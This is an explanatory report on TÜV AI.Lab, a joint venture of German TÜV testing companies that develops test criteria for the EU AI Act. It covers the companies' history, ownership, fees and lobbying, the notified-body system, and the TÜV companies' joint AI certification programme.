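# TÜV AI.Lab: founding, ownership and purpose of the German testing companies' joint venture

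## The TÜV companies and the EU system of product testing

TÜV AI.Lab is a company in Berlin. Five German testing companies founded it in October 2023 to work out how to test whether AI systems comply with the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), which was still a draft at the time. The lab develops criteria and test methods but does not assess products or issue certificates. That is the business of its owners, the TÜV companies, which already assess and certify lifts, pressure vessels and medical devices.

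TÜV is short for Technischer Überwachungsverein, "technical inspection association". Most Germans know the name from the licence-plate sticker that shows a car is roadworthy. Several separate firms share the name and compete with one another. They earn part of their income by checking products, much of which European law leaves to private bodies.

### From boiler associations to testing groups

In January 1865 the steam boiler of a Mannheim brewery blew up, killing one man and injuring four others. According to *150th anniversary of the foundation of TÜV* (2015), the brewery had maintained the boiler badly and was running it with too little water and too much pressure. On 6 January 1866, 22 companies in the Baden region that owned boilers founded an association, which they ran themselves, to inspect and insure them. TÜV SÜD (2016) dates its history from that day. Inspection was voluntary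 and followed an English model. According to Deutschlandmuseum's *Origin of the TÜV*, it worked well enough that the state gave up its own inspections.

Boiler owners elsewhere copied the idea, in Hamburg in 1869 and in the textile towns of Elberfeld and Barmen (now Wuppertal) in 1872. Between 1877 and 1890 more than 200 boiler explosions killed nearly 200 people in the German Empire, according to TÜV NORD's *From DÜV to TÜV* (2016), and by 1900 there were 28 associations, whose 273 engineers oversaw more than 89,000 boilers. TÜV Rheinland's figures for the effect of this oversight are 18 explosions among 60,000 boilers in 1879 and 14 among 140,000 twenty years later, a fall from three per 10,000 boilers to one.

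It is unclear how much of the fall was due to the associations. These accounts come from the companies' own histories, and the boilers were changing too. DW, Germany's international broadcaster, notes that early boilers suffered from poor steel, riveting and welding. If both companies' counts are right, the associations were also monitoring less than two thirds of the country's boilers at the end of the century.

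The state then extended the associations' work beyond boilers to electrical installations, lifts and motor vehicles, and inspectors employed by private associations came to carry out public tasks. The name TÜV dates from the Nazi period. TÜV Rheinland dates the renaming to 1936, when the regime brought the associations under central control, while TÜV NORD dates it to 1938. After the war the associations again ran themselves, each in its own region.

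Deregulation turned the TÜV organisations into competitors. The German government first opened the periodic inspection of cars to other providers. An ordinance of 2002 then did the same for boilers, pressure vessels, lifts and filling stations, which previously only a TÜV could inspect. Any authorised inspection body could now do this work anywhere in Germany. The associations had begun to reorganise before the ordinance. In 1993 TÜV Rheinland split its business. The association kept the inspections it did on the state's behalf, and a new stock corporation took over the rest, including everything abroad. RWTÜV, the former association for the Rhine and Ruhr, built a similar group in the same year. In 2004 it merged its traditional testing services with those of two northern associations to form today's TÜV NORD, as RWTÜV's *The Profile* recounts.

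### Who owns them, and how big they are

The old associations still exist as owners of the TÜV companies. TÜV Rheinland has the simplest arrangement. Its *Organisation and Bodies* names TÜV Rheinland Berlin Brandenburg Pfalz e.V. as the sole shareholder of TÜV Rheinland AG, the holding company that runs the group. An e.V. is a German registered association, which has members rather than shareholders, so investors cannot buy shares in it.

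TÜV SÜD differs slightly from this pattern. Its association owns 74.9 percent and a foundation owns 25.1 percent, and both have transferred their shareholder rights to a separate partnership. TÜV SÜD's annual report, the *Geschäftsbericht 2025*, presents this structure as a guarantee of independence. The structure keeps the capital market out, but it does not affect the company's independence from customers, which is the harder problem for a testing company. Ownership by an association also does not make the TÜV groups charities, as their profits show.

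| Group | Head office | Revenue 2025 | Operating profit 2025 | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TÜV SÜD | Munich | €3.64 billion | €216 million | 30,526 (end of 2025) |
| TÜV Rheinland | Cologne | €2.98 billion | €242 million | 28,550 (end of 2025) |
| TÜV NORD | Hanover | €1.79 billion | €97 million | 17,500 (June 2026) |

The figures for TÜV SÜD come from its annual report, and those for TÜV Rheinland from its *2025 Annual Results* (2026). TÜV NORD's revenue and profit come from its audited group accounts, *Konzernabschluss, Konzernlagebericht und Bestätigungsvermerk*, and its headcount from its entry in the Lobbyregister, the German parliament's public register of lobbyists (*Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2026). Together the three companies had revenue of about €8.4 billion, which would be roughly 7 percent of the world market for testing, inspection and certification, based on TÜV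 SÜD's estimate of €116 billion.

The TÜV companies compete with one another in this market. TÜV SÜD writes that three of its largest competitors are based in Germany, presumably TÜV Rheinland, TÜV NORD and DEKRA, a testing group outside the TÜV family. Some TÜV companies are also linked through shareholdings. TÜV Thüringen e.V., the association in the eastern state of Thuringia, is a shareholder of RWTÜV GmbH, which holds a stake in TÜV NORD AG.

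### The TÜV-Verband

The companies pursue their shared interests through a trade association in Berlin, the TÜV-Verband (formerly VdTÜV). Its own August 2026 entry in the Lobbyregister, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), lists 14 members, all of them organisations but not all TÜV companies. *Bericht über die freiwillige Abschlussprüfung des Jahresabschlusses zum 31. Dezember 2025* (2026), by the association's auditor, AWADO, shows that TÜV members paid €3.52 million of the €3.75 million in membership fees in 2025, or 94 percent. Industrial and associate members paid the rest. The association employed about 35 people on average, far fewer than the groups it represents.

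The heads of the three largest groups also lead the association. Dirk Stenkamp, chairman of the board of TÜV NORD, chairs its presidium. His deputies are Michael Fübi, chief executive of TÜV Rheinland, and Patrick Vollmer, who became chief executive of TÜV SÜD in February 2026. Joachim Bühler, the presidium's managing member, runs the association.

The association's statutes give it both technical and political work. In what it calls the exchange of experience, it collects what members learn in their inspections, shares it among them and tries to make sure that they all handle the same job in the same way. It also draws up rules and guidelines, and helps build and operate systems of testing, certification and accreditation. Its political work is to help shape laws and standards, advise parliaments and ministries in Germany and the EU, and speak for its members in public. The statutes also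 require it to serve the common good in technology unselfishly, which is unusual for a trade association but fits the history.

The association offers to help members develop technical standards, products and services jointly. The members compete with each other, but they have a reason to cooperate because they share a name, and a customer who hears that "the TÜV" passed a faulty product may not ask which company it was.

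### How a product gets its CE mark

European product law splits the work between legislators, standards committees, manufacturers and testing bodies. The basic design dates from 1985, and its current form, the New Legislative Framework, from 2008. A circular saw for wood, for example, falls under the Machinery Directive of 2006, which a new regulation is due to replace in January 2027.

The system starts with the law, which is deliberately general because legislators could not keep up with technical detail. The directive obliges the manufacturer to protect people from moving parts, for example, but does not prescribe the dimensions of the guard over a blade.

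Standards supply the technical detail. European standards organisations such as CEN write them at the request of the European Commission, in committees where manufacturers and testing companies are well represented. When the Commission cites such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, it becomes a harmonised standard, and a product that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. Using the standard is voluntary, but a manufacturer who chooses another solution has to show from scratch that it is good enough.

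The third step is conformity assessment, the procedure that shows a product meets the legal requirements before it goes on sale. For most machines the manufacturer does this alone, through a procedure called internal control, in which it analyses the risks, runs the tests and compiles a technical file. The directive also lists more dangerous machines, including certain circular saws. Their manufacturers may use internal control only if they have followed harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Otherwise they must go to a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated to carry out assessments under that law. The notified body either examines the design and a specimen of the saw, or audits and approves the manufacturer's whole quality system.

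Finally, the manufacturer signs an EU declaration of conformity and affixes the CE mark. The manufacturer is responsible for the declaration even if a notified body has issued a certificate. In most cases no authority has checked the product before it goes on sale, although the CE mark is easily mistaken for an official seal of approval. State market surveillance inspectors become involved only afterwards, and they can order corrections or a recall.

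Medical devices follow the same sequence, but the threshold for outside assessment is much lower. Manufacturers assess most products in the lowest risk class, such as ordinary wheelchairs, themselves, while everything in the higher classes must be assessed by a notified body. Legislators set this threshold separately in each law, including the AI Act, and it determines how much compulsory business companies like the TÜVs get.

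The TÜV companies also issue some certificates that are voluntary. Since mid-2025, for example, TÜV Rheinland has offered certification to ISO 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI systems. Its first certificates under the standard went to companies in Italy, Japan and Mexico. Such a certificate does not establish that any particular product complies with the AI Act.

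### How a testing company becomes a notified body

A testing company cannot appoint itself, and usually qualifies for appointment through accreditation, in which a national accreditation body examines whether the company is competent, impartial and reliable. Regulation 765/2008 provides for one such body in each member state, so that accreditation bodies do not compete for customers by being lenient. Germany's is the Deutsche Akkreditierungsstelle (DAkkS).

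Designation is a separate step, in which a public authority decides that the company meets the conditions of a given law and notifies the Commission and the other member states, hence the term "notified body". The other states have two weeks to object if the company holds an accreditation, and two months if it does not. Accreditation is the normal route, but a state can notify a company without it by supplying other evidence of the company's competence. For medical devices, EU law also requires experts from the Commission and other member states to join the national authority in assessing the applicant.

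After that, the accreditation body carries out regular reassessments, and the designating authority can restrict, suspend or withdraw the designation. The Commission can also investigate if it doubts that a body is still competent.

The testing companies complain about how long accreditation takes. *Akkreditierungs-Readiness als Voraussetzung für einen funktionierenden EU-Binnenmarkt* (June 2026), the TÜV-Verband's position paper on the planned revision of the framework, describes accreditation bodies that do not yet accept applications under a new law, have not finished their assessment criteria or lack qualified assessors. Testing companies in member states with faster accreditation can then start selling their services while equally qualified ones elsewhere wait. The 2008 regulation lets a company turn to another country's accreditation body if its own does not offer the service, but does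 not make clear who decides whether that is the case. The association wants companies to have an automatic right to go abroad, though they would still undergo the full technical assessment. Its members would gain from this, but the bottleneck it describes is plausible for any new law. The AI Act is the first of the paper's examples.

Each designation as a notified body covers one law and specified types of product, and belongs to a particular company within a group. The three large groups hold many designations. TÜV SÜD Product Service, TÜV Rheinland LGA Products and TÜV NORD CERT are all notified bodies for medical devices, and each group has one for machinery too. They also have designations for lifts and pressure equipment, fields that grew directly out of the boiler business. The TÜV-Verband organises the interest group of Germany's notified bodies for medical devices.

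### Who pays

The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body that assesses its product. This creates a conflict of interest, because a body known for strictness may lose customers to a more lenient one. EU law tries to limit this conflict with rules on independence. A notified body may not tie its managers' or assessors' pay to the number of assessments or their results. It also may not design, make or sell the products it assesses, or give advice that would compromise its judgement. The restriction on advice matters for groups like TÜV SÜD, which sell technical consulting and training as well as testing.

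The rules have not prevented failures. In the best-known European case, the French company PIP filled breast implants with industrial silicone while TÜV Rheinland was the notified body for its quality system. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits or test devices, though it had to act on signs that something was wrong. The newer Medical Device Regulation does require unannounced audits. TÜV SÜD has also faced press criticism over a hip replacement it certified for the Austrian producer Falcon Medical, DW reported.

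TÜV SÜD's gravest case lies outside EU product law, but there too the company whose property was assessed paid for the assessment. In January 2019 a mining dam collapsed at Brumadinho in Brazil, killing around 270 people. A few months earlier, a Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD had attested the dam's stability for the mining company that owned it. The special committee that TÜV SÜD's supervisory board set up to deal with the disaster met five times in 2025.

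## How the company was founded and who owns it

Before the company existed, the TÜV-Verband ran a project with almost the same name, the TÜV AI Lab. The association described it to the digital affairs committee of the Bundestag, the German parliament, which held a hearing on the draft AI Act on 26 September 2022. The *Stellungnahme zum Fragenkatalog* (2022), the association's written answers to the committee's 18 questions, mentions the project only once, in reply to a question about blockchain, AI and whether either is worth the resources it consumes.

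### The association's AI Lab project

According to that answer, the project was to work out the technical and regulatory requirements that AI creates and to support the development of future standards for testing safety-critical AI applications. The association also wanted it to examine the tension between AI and sustainability, which was close to what the committee had asked. The project must have started before the hearing, because it already had a page on the association's website.

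Its head came from one of the member companies. *TÜV MeetUp*, an announcement by the German online-safety initiative klicksafe, introduces Dirk Schlesinger as chief digital officer of TÜV SÜD and head of the TÜV AI Lab. This presumably means the association's project, since the later company has a different chief executive. At the event, a panel discussion on certifying AI, Schlesinger argued for certification to fellow panellists who would shape the rules: a Green member of the Bundestag, a senior interior ministry official, a board member of the digital industry association Bitkom and a consumer advocate.

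The 2022 statement also suggests that the association wanted such a project because it was seeking work for its members for which the methods were still missing. It asked for notified bodies to examine every high-risk AI system before sale, and assured the committee that they were competent to do so. It argued that accreditation regularly proves that these bodies have qualified staff and suitable test instruments. But accreditation could not yet prove competence under an AI law that did not exist in 2022, even if it may well prove competence in testing lifts. In another answer, the TÜV-Verband conceded that turning ethical principles into usable test tools and methods would take more work from legislators and standards committees.

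Besides its own project, it supported the AI Quality & Testing Hubs, which politicians in Hesse, North Rhine-Westphalia and Berlin were promoting as places to pool research, training data, simulation environments and courses for AI providers. The state of Hesse and VDE, the German association for electrical engineering, had already founded the first hub, with the TÜV-Verband as a partner.

### The founding in October 2023

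In October 2023 five TÜV companies founded TÜV AI.Lab as a separate company. It appears to be the successor to the association's project, since the two have very similar names and tasks. The founders were TÜV SÜD, TÜV Rheinland, TÜV NORD, TÜV Hessen and TÜV Thüringen, according to *TÜV AI.Lab GmbH*, the lab's profile on the EUSAiR website. EUSAiR is an EU project on regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised environments for trying out AI systems. The lab contributes to the project's work on operational requirements and compliance standards.

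According to the profile, the lab wants to work out how companies can apply the AI Act's requirements in practice, and to make Europe a "hotspot" for trustworthy AI. The second goal is too vague to hold anyone to. The lab pursues the first through quantifiable conformity criteria, suitable test methods and work on standards. For example, the Act requires a high-risk AI system to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, but an assessor has to know how to measure accuracy in a given product and what score is good enough.

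Populer, a website whose company profile of the lab appears to repeat the lab's own wording, says the lab is also meant to support the TÜV companies in developing "innovative AI applications in safety-critical areas", such as vehicles, medicine and robotics. Taken literally, this would be a problem for companies that want to be notified bodies, since a notified body may not design the products it assesses. The phrasing is probably just loose, because the rest of the profile is about test scenarios, standards and use cases for particular industries. But it does make clear that the lab works for the TÜV companies. EUSAiR calls the lab an "independent joint venture", but it can hardly be independent of its owners, who would be the main users of its methods.

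The company was founded in October 2023, before the European Parliament and the member states agreed on the content of the AI Act that December, so nobody could yet be sure which systems would need an outside assessment. The company was less than two months old when VDE's *Newly founded MISSION KI initiative develops seal of approval for artificial intelligence* (2023) listed the TÜV AI Lab on 27 November among the organisations working on such a seal, alongside VDE itself, the research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, the auditing firm PwC Germany, CertifAI and the AI Quality & Testing Hub. Partnerships of this kind usually take longer to arrange, so the talks probably began while the lab was still a project of the association.

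The five founders have their head offices in Munich, Cologne, Hanover, Darmstadt and Erfurt. Berlin was probably chosen for the lab because the TÜV-Verband, the Bundestag and most of the ministries the lab would deal with are there. The choice also spared the founders from having to favour one of their own cities.

### The chief executive

Franziska Weindauer runs the company. AIDAQ's *Franziska Weindauer*, a speaker profile for a panel on implementing the AI Act, lists her earlier posts as head of policy at Bitkom, adviser to a member of the European Parliament, and senior adviser on digital policy in the Federal Chancellery, the German head of government's office. She studied European Studies in the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and Turkey.

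Her background is in policy, whereas Schlesinger came to the association's project from a testing company. Her knowledge of Brussels and the Chancellery would have been useful in 2023, when the law the lab was concerned with was still under negotiation, though a policy background is not the obvious choice for a firm that develops test methods. Her time at Bitkom is also relevant, because Bitkom represents the digital industry, including many of the companies whose AI systems the TÜV companies hope to assess.

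### Five founders, four groups

EUSAiR names the founders without giving their percentages. A GmbH must file a list of its shareholders and their stakes with the commercial register, and that list would also show whether any stake has changed hands since 2023. The owners of a joint venture need not hold equal shares, and these founders differ greatly in size. Their membership fees to the TÜV-Verband roughly indicate the differences. The table uses figures from AWADO's audit report for 2024 and covers all the association's ordinary TÜV members.

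| Member of the TÜV-Verband | Seat | Fee in 2024 | Founder of TÜV AI.Lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| TÜV SÜD group, including TÜV Hessen | Munich and Darmstadt | €1,212,130 | Yes, both companies |
| TÜV NORD | Hanover | €1,000,751 | Yes |
| TÜV Rheinland | Cologne | €955,375 | Yes |
| TÜV Saarland | Sulzbach | €125,243 | No |
| TÜV Thüringen | Erfurt | €124,991 | Yes |

TÜV Hessen shares a row with TÜV SÜD because AWADO counts it as part of the TÜV SÜD group. If TÜV SÜD decides how TÜV Hessen votes, only four of the lab's five shareholders vote independently. The state of Hesse also holds a stake in TÜV Hessen, and so has an indirect interest in the lab. Hesse also co-founded the first AI Quality & Testing Hub, so it is connected to two of the partners in MISSION KI.

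TÜV Thüringen has a weaker link to TÜV NORD through its shares in RWTÜV GmbH. According to RWTÜV, another association, RWTÜV e.V., owns the majority of RWTÜV GmbH through a holding company. TÜV Thüringen can benefit from its shares when TÜV NORD does well, but they do not allow it to direct TÜV NORD or give TÜV NORD any say over TÜV Thüringen.

How much control this gives TÜV SÜD depends on the percentages. If the founders held equal shares, TÜV SÜD and TÜV Hessen would together hold 40 percent of the lab. If the shares were proportional to the founders' 2024 fees, the two would hold about 37 percent, TÜV NORD 30, TÜV Rheinland 29 and TÜV Thüringen 4. In either case, TÜV SÜD would lack a majority and would need the support of at least one other group to pass an ordinary decision.

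Blocking a change to the articles of association is easier, because German law requires three quarters of the votes cast to change those of a GmbH. TÜV SÜD and TÜV Hessen could therefore block a change together under both splits, while TÜV NORD and TÜV Rheinland could each do so alone only under the split by fees. Joint ventures often agree on stricter rules, such as unanimity for important decisions, and competitors would have good reason to want them.

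### The TÜV-Verband's part

The TÜV-Verband, the association to which the five founding companies belong, ran the earlier project and presented it to parliament, but is not itself a founder of the lab. The two are easy to confuse because they share the TÜV name and because the lab later joined the association. On 12 September 2024 the association's presidium decided to admit TÜV AI.Lab GmbH as an extraordinary member from 29 October, about a year after the lab was founded. AWADO's list also includes TÜV Austria, the German armed forces' technical inspection office, a plant-monitoring unit of the drug maker Boehringer Ingelheim and a Swiss inspection association. The lab paid €1,249.50 for the rest of 2024, while TÜV Austria paid €80,000 for the full year.

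The lab is legally separate from the association, but the same people have influence over both. When the presidium admitted the lab, the presidium's chairman was Michael Fübi of TÜV Rheinland, and his deputies were Dirk Stenkamp of TÜV NORD and Johannes Bußmann, then chief executive of TÜV SÜD. The heads of the three largest founders were in effect admitting their own company. The founders also paid about 90 percent of the association's membership fees that year. The association seems unlikely to take a position on AI testing that the lab's owners dislike.

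A separate company can sign contracts and join EU projects in its own name, and association members that do not want to take part need not share the cost. The members could also have kept the work inside the association, which had a way to pay for joint projects. In 2024 it charged €1.36 million in levies to cover shared costs such as events, committees and studies.

Having a separate company also partly separates the development of test methods from lobbying, which remains a large part of the association's work. The association reported spending between €1.12 million and €1.13 million on lobbying in 2025, with the equivalent of 6.33 full-time lobbyists, according to the Lobbyregister. Patrick Gilroy and Johannes Kröhnert, the two contacts named on the 2022 statement, were still among its registered lobbyists in August 2026. If the same office wrote the test criteria, people could suspect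 that the criteria served the campaign for compulsory testing. A separate company reduces that suspicion but does not remove it, because its owners gain from compulsory testing whichever office writes the criteria.

### The companies outside the lab

TÜV Saarland is the only ordinary TÜV member of the association that did not help found the lab. TÜV Thüringen pays almost exactly the same membership fee and did take part, so size does not explain TÜV Saarland's absence. TÜV Saarland's *Geprüfte KI-Anwendung* (2025) advertises the company's own seal for AI applications, meant to show customers that a system is reliable and fair.

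TÜV Austria, a separate company in Vienna, was not a founder either. It already had its own venture, the testing hub TRUSTIFAI in Upper Austria. TÜV AUSTRIA's *The Seal of Quality for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) presented the hub in July 2023, three months before the German companies founded TÜV AI.Lab.

DEKRA and SGS-TÜV GmbH both helped fund the association's technical exchange in 2024, but neither is a founder of the lab. DEKRA, the large competitor outside the TÜV family, paid €109,930. SGS-TÜV, which carries the TÜV name but is not a member of the association, paid €16,000. A buyer who sees "TÜV" on an AI seal therefore cannot assume that the company behind it has any part in TÜV AI.Lab or tests by the lab's criteria.

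## Legal form, staff, funding and division of work with the owners

TÜV AI.Lab is a GmbH, a German private limited company. This form is common for joint ventures, partly because the owners are not liable for the company's debts. If the lab failed, its creditors could not collect from TÜV SÜD or TÜV Rheinland. The GmbH form also gives the owners more control than the phrase "independent joint venture" suggests.

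### What the owners can decide

A GmbH comes into existence only when the court enters it in the commercial register. Before that, its founders have to agree on articles of association. *Handelsregister* (2026), the city of Berlin's guide to registering a GmbH, lists what the articles must contain, including the company's purpose and share capital. The capital must be at least €25,000, but it is a poor guide to what a company spends, since the owners can pay in more at any time or buy services from it. The lab's registered purpose is more informative, because it would show whether the lab is limited to its present role of developing methods or could one day test products itself, in competition with its owners.

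As managing director, Franziska Weindauer runs the lab's daily business and signs contracts for it. Because the lab is a GmbH, its shareholders appoint the managing director, can normally dismiss her at any time and can give her binding instructions, even about a single project. Shareholders have much less power in a stock corporation such as TÜV Rheinland AG, where the management board normally runs the company independently.

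TÜV SÜD describes the lab in almost the same words as EUSAiR, including "independent joint venture", so the phrase is probably the lab's own. It is accurate in the narrow sense that an owner without a majority of the votes cannot instruct the managing director alone, because an instruction requires a shareholder resolution. If TÜV NORD wanted the lab to drop a test that its customers found too expensive, it would have to persuade other owners first. But if the owners agreed, Weindauer would normally have to comply. The founders could have limited the owners' right to give instructions in the articles, for example by leaving technical questions to the management.

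The law requires a GmbH to have a supervisory board only if it employs more than 500 people, and the lab employs far fewer. Its owners can still set up a supervisory or advisory board. Owners of a joint venture usually give the seats to their own managers, which would not make the lab more independent, though appointing outside researchers and consumer advocates might.

Each shareholder of a GmbH also has the right to see the company's books and ask about its affairs. This is awkward when the shareholders are competitors, because the lab may learn things about one owner's customers or test results that the others would like to know. The managing director can refuse a request if there is reason to fear that the shareholder will use the information for purposes unrelated to the company and harm it, but the refusal requires a shareholder resolution.

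### Staff

EUSAiR names four people from the lab who are involved in its project: Weindauer; Leonie Löbenberg, an AI solution architect; Alexander von Janowski, an AI certification manager; and Ulrike Kuschel, accountant and team manager. They are not the lab's whole workforce, but Kuschel's double role suggests a small company. An online company profile puts the lab at 11 to 50 employees, too wide a range to be very useful. The lab's own filings would be a better source, since the notes to a GmbH's annual accounts normally state the average number of employees.

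The lab has a certification manager, although it does not certify anything. Test criteria are useless if an assessor cannot apply them, so the lab needs people who know how an assessment works in practice.

Staff spend some of their time explaining the AI Act to businesses. On 19 September 2024, Weindauer and von Janowski led a session at an event on AI in small and medium-sized companies (*Prüfung und Zertifizierung von KI in der Praxis*, 2024). They introduced the Act and certification, had participants sort AI systems into risk classes, and then covered technical fairness testing.

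The lab has to work out, for example, how to test AI systems for fairness. A system that screens job applications might reject qualified women more often than equally qualified men. To test for this, an assessor needs to know which error rates to compare, how many applications to run through the system and how large a gap is acceptable. The answers depend on what the system is for. Weindauer and von Janowski similarly note in their slides that the Act regulates applications of AI, not the technology itself.

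### Money

Neither EUSAiR's nor TÜV SÜD's description of the lab includes a budget. The annual accounts would only partly fill this gap, because a small GmbH has to publish its balance sheet but not its income statement. The balance sheet would show capital the owners had paid in as equity, but it would not separately show fees they had paid for the lab's work during the year.

Most of the lab's money probably comes from its five owners, since their trade association, the TÜV-Verband, does not seem to be paying for it. The association's 2025 balance sheet, audited by AWADO, shows no shareholding in any company. Its financial assets are €6.4 million set aside for pensions and a small holding of fund shares. It recorded €3,800 of spending under "projects" in 2024 and none in 2025. It could hardly afford to support a second organisation, having lost €452,000 in 2025 and ended the year with equity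 of €528,000.

The association's accounts also allow a guess at the lab's costs. In 2025 the association paid a little over €100,000 per employee in wages and social contributions. If the lab, which is also in Berlin, pays about the same, a staff of 11 would cost it roughly €1.2 million a year and a staff of 50 a little over €5 million. Rent, computing and outside experts would add to that. Even the higher staff cost is less than 0.1% of the revenue of the three largest owners.

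Public projects may also bring in some money. Partners in EU projects such as EUSAiR usually receive a grant for part or all of their costs, but EUSAiR's profile of the lab mentions only its tasks. The German government funded MISSION KI, an initiative for an AI quality seal, and the lab was taking part in it by November 2023. According to VDE's *Verifiable AI quality* (2025), the project presented a quality standard and an online testing portal two years later for AI systems below the Act's high-risk threshold. It is unclear how much of either project's money reached the lab. Grants would make the lab less dependent on its owners, but only while the projects last.

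### From the lab's criteria to a TÜV certificate

The TÜV companies' first joint certification programme for AI shows how the lab and its owners divide the work. According to the TÜV-Verband's *TÜV-Organisationen entwickeln Zertifizierung für vertrauenswürdige KI*, published on 7 September 2026, pilot partners were trying out the programme, and other companies would be able to use it from the end of the year. The heads of the TÜV organisations launched it on 26 November at the TÜV AICon, a conference in Berlin. The TÜV-Verband's *TÜV-Organisationen bringen KI-Zertifizierung in den Regelbetrieb* shows that the start of regular operation had by then moved to 2027.

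The journalist René Hesse (2026) reports in *TÜV startet 2027 gemeinsames KI-Zertifizierungsprogramm* that the lab developed the procedures. Joachim Bühler, who runs the TÜV-Verband, says in an announcement reprinted by the IT magazine *manage it* that the TÜV organisations jointly developed the criteria and will use them to test AI applications. The two accounts are compatible because TÜV organisations own the lab. From 2027, a customer will go to a TÜV company, which will examine the system and decide whether to issue a certificate.

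The programme has three modules:

- AI Core Check covers basic quality and safety requirements for AI systems outside the high-risk category.
- AI Risk Coverage deals with the risks of a particular use. The TÜV company checks, from documents and on site, how the provider limits them.
- AI Assurance adds tests of selected properties of the system, such as how well it copes with unexpected input.

A chatbot that advises families on nursing care risks giving wrong information about the benefits a patient can claim. For AI Risk Coverage, an assessor might read the provider's risk analysis and then visit to check whether trained staff review the chatbot's answers. For AI Assurance, a tester might ask the chatbot misspelled, vague or misleading questions and count the wrong answers. The second kind of evidence is harder to obtain but also harder to fake, because it concerns what the system does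 and not only what the provider has planned and written down.

Customers can choose each module separately, and the evidence they must supply depends on the use and its risks. This keeps the cost down for simple systems, but two products with a TÜV certificate may have gone through very different examinations. Hesse rightly argues that a certificate has to make clear what the TÜV company examined.

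The pilot had three partners: the software company Phnx Alpha, the police of the state of Baden-Württemberg and CoPilot Pflege, whose name suggests an AI assistant for nursing care. The TÜV-Verband calls the pilot a success. Three cases can show whether assessors and customers can work with the procedure, but finding out whether certified systems cause less harm than others would take many more systems and a longer period. According to Hesse, the lessons from the pilot are still to go into the final criteria, so the TÜV organisations announced the programme before they had finished its rules.

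The TÜV companies will still compete for customers, but common criteria should prevent them from winning business within the programme by offering a shorter checklist. They could still apply the checklist more leniently, especially in AI Risk Coverage, where an assessor has to judge whether a provider's precautions are good enough.

The programme is voluntary, and its certificates are not conformity assessments under the AI Act. The Act sets its own procedures for high-risk systems, and meeting the TÜV criteria, unlike meeting a harmonised standard, does not create a presumption of compliance. AI Core Check excludes high-risk systems, but the other two modules may well be open to them. A provider could probably reuse some of the documents and test results in the legal procedure, but would still have to go through it.

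Customers could easily confuse the two. For instance, the Act treats several police uses of AI as high-risk, and a citizen who hears that a police system has a TÜV certificate may assume that the TÜV has confirmed that the system is legal.

The lab's work on standards could bring its voluntary criteria closer to the legal requirements. If its methods became part of a harmonised standard, assessors at every notified body, including the TÜV companies' competitors, could use them. If the standard used different methods, the lab would have to revise its criteria or leave its owners with two sets of tests for similar requirements.

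### The AI Act Risk Navigator

A company has to know which risk class its system belongs to before it can plan any assessment. The AI Act Risk Navigator, a free online tool from TÜV SÜD and the lab, gives companies a first indication of how the Act classifies their AI systems and models. The result is not a legal ruling, and the provider remains responsible for classifying the system or model correctly.

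TÜV SÜD runs the tool at a web address that includes its own name, and mentions it when advertising its paid "Attestation of Conformity" service. The lab gets its work in front of businesses, and TÜV SÜD reaches potential customers as they learn that they may have obligations under the Act. The Act lets the providers of many high-risk systems carry out the assessment themselves, although TÜV SÜD tells these businesses that AI products in the higher risk classes must go to a notified body.

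### What the owners kept for themselves

The TÜV companies can still do AI work outside the lab, and TÜV SÜD has kept the most for itself. Besides the Attestation of Conformity, it has a certification mark for low-risk AI, aimed at manufacturers and operators whose systems are not subject to the Act's strict requirements. According to Valve World Expo's *New TÜV SÜD Certification Mark for Low Risk AI*, the first uses include software that saves energy by controlling a building's automatic sliding doors, and driverless vehicles that move goods around a warehouse or factory.

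This mark largely overlaps with AI Core Check. The maker of a sliding door could presumably choose between TÜV SÜD's own mark and the joint certificate, or have its system evaluated against the MISSION KI standard. TÜV SÜD may eventually merge its mark into the joint programme. Until then, it has a reason to steer customers towards its own mark, which it does not have to share with TÜV Rheinland and TÜV NORD.

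TÜV SÜD's other venture is AIQURIS, a Singapore company formerly called AI Procured. TÜV SÜD was the lead investor in its first funding round, alongside FutureLabs Ventures. Two co-founders, Andreas Hauser and Martin Saerbeck, manage the company. AIQURIS helps organisations that want to buy AI assess a product's risks, check the vendor and bring the product into use. The lab's criteria, by contrast, are for examining the systems that providers and operators submit to a TÜV company.

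The two businesses could still overlap, since AIQURIS might recommend a product that TÜV SÜD has certified, or warn a buyer against one. Advising buyers is less of a problem for a testing company than advising the manufacturers whose products it assesses, but TÜV SÜD would have an interest in AIQURIS's advice agreeing with its own certifications. TÜV SÜD presented AI Procured as a fit with its core business of testing, inspection and certification.

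Training is another business the owners run separately. TÜV Rheinland's *Nachfrage nach KI-Weiterbildung steigt* (2025) reports that the company offers about 50 AI courses to companies and private customers, and that the most popular subjects include the legal requirements of the AI Act. The courses listed in TÜV NORD's *Künstliche Intelligenz* range from social media marketing to programming neural networks. They include a basic course on evaluating and safeguarding AI models, and a seminar on duties under the Act and on building an AI management system to ISO 42001. TÜV NORD can sell such courses now, regardless of what the Act eventually requires notified bodies to assess.

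## Why the TÜV companies want to assess AI under the AI Act

In 2022 the TÜV-Verband wanted notified bodies to examine every high-risk AI system before sale. Article 43 of the AI Act instead assigns each kind of high-risk system to an assessment procedure, and providers assess their own systems for most of the sensitive uses on the Act's list. The market for compulsory assessments is therefore much smaller than the one the association lobbied for, and the EU has since postponed its start.

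### Which systems need a notified body

The surest business for the TÜV companies is assessing AI in products that notified bodies already assess. Eleven product laws, including those on medical devices, lifts and pressure equipment, set out the procedure the provider must follow, and the Act adds its requirements for high-risk AI to that assessment. These requirements cover training data, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity, among other things.

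EU law puts software that informs a diagnosis, such as a program that looks for tumours in CT scans, in one of the higher risk classes for medical devices, so its maker already needs a notified body. Under the AI Act, that body will also have to check, for example, whether the training scans came from patients like those the hospitals will examine. It can ask for the training and test data, and order further tests or run its own. If these checks are not enough, it can inspect the trained model.

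A different rule applies to the biometric systems listed in the Act, which include those that identify people at a distance, sort them by sensitive traits or read their emotions. According to Springlex (2024), an online edition of the Act, a provider needs a notified body if there are no harmonised standards for the requirements or if it has not fully applied them. Otherwise it may choose internal control. If the police or the immigration authorities are to use the system, the market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place. This removes the best-known customers for face recognition from the TÜV companies' market, which still includes call-centre software that infers a customer's mood from their voice.

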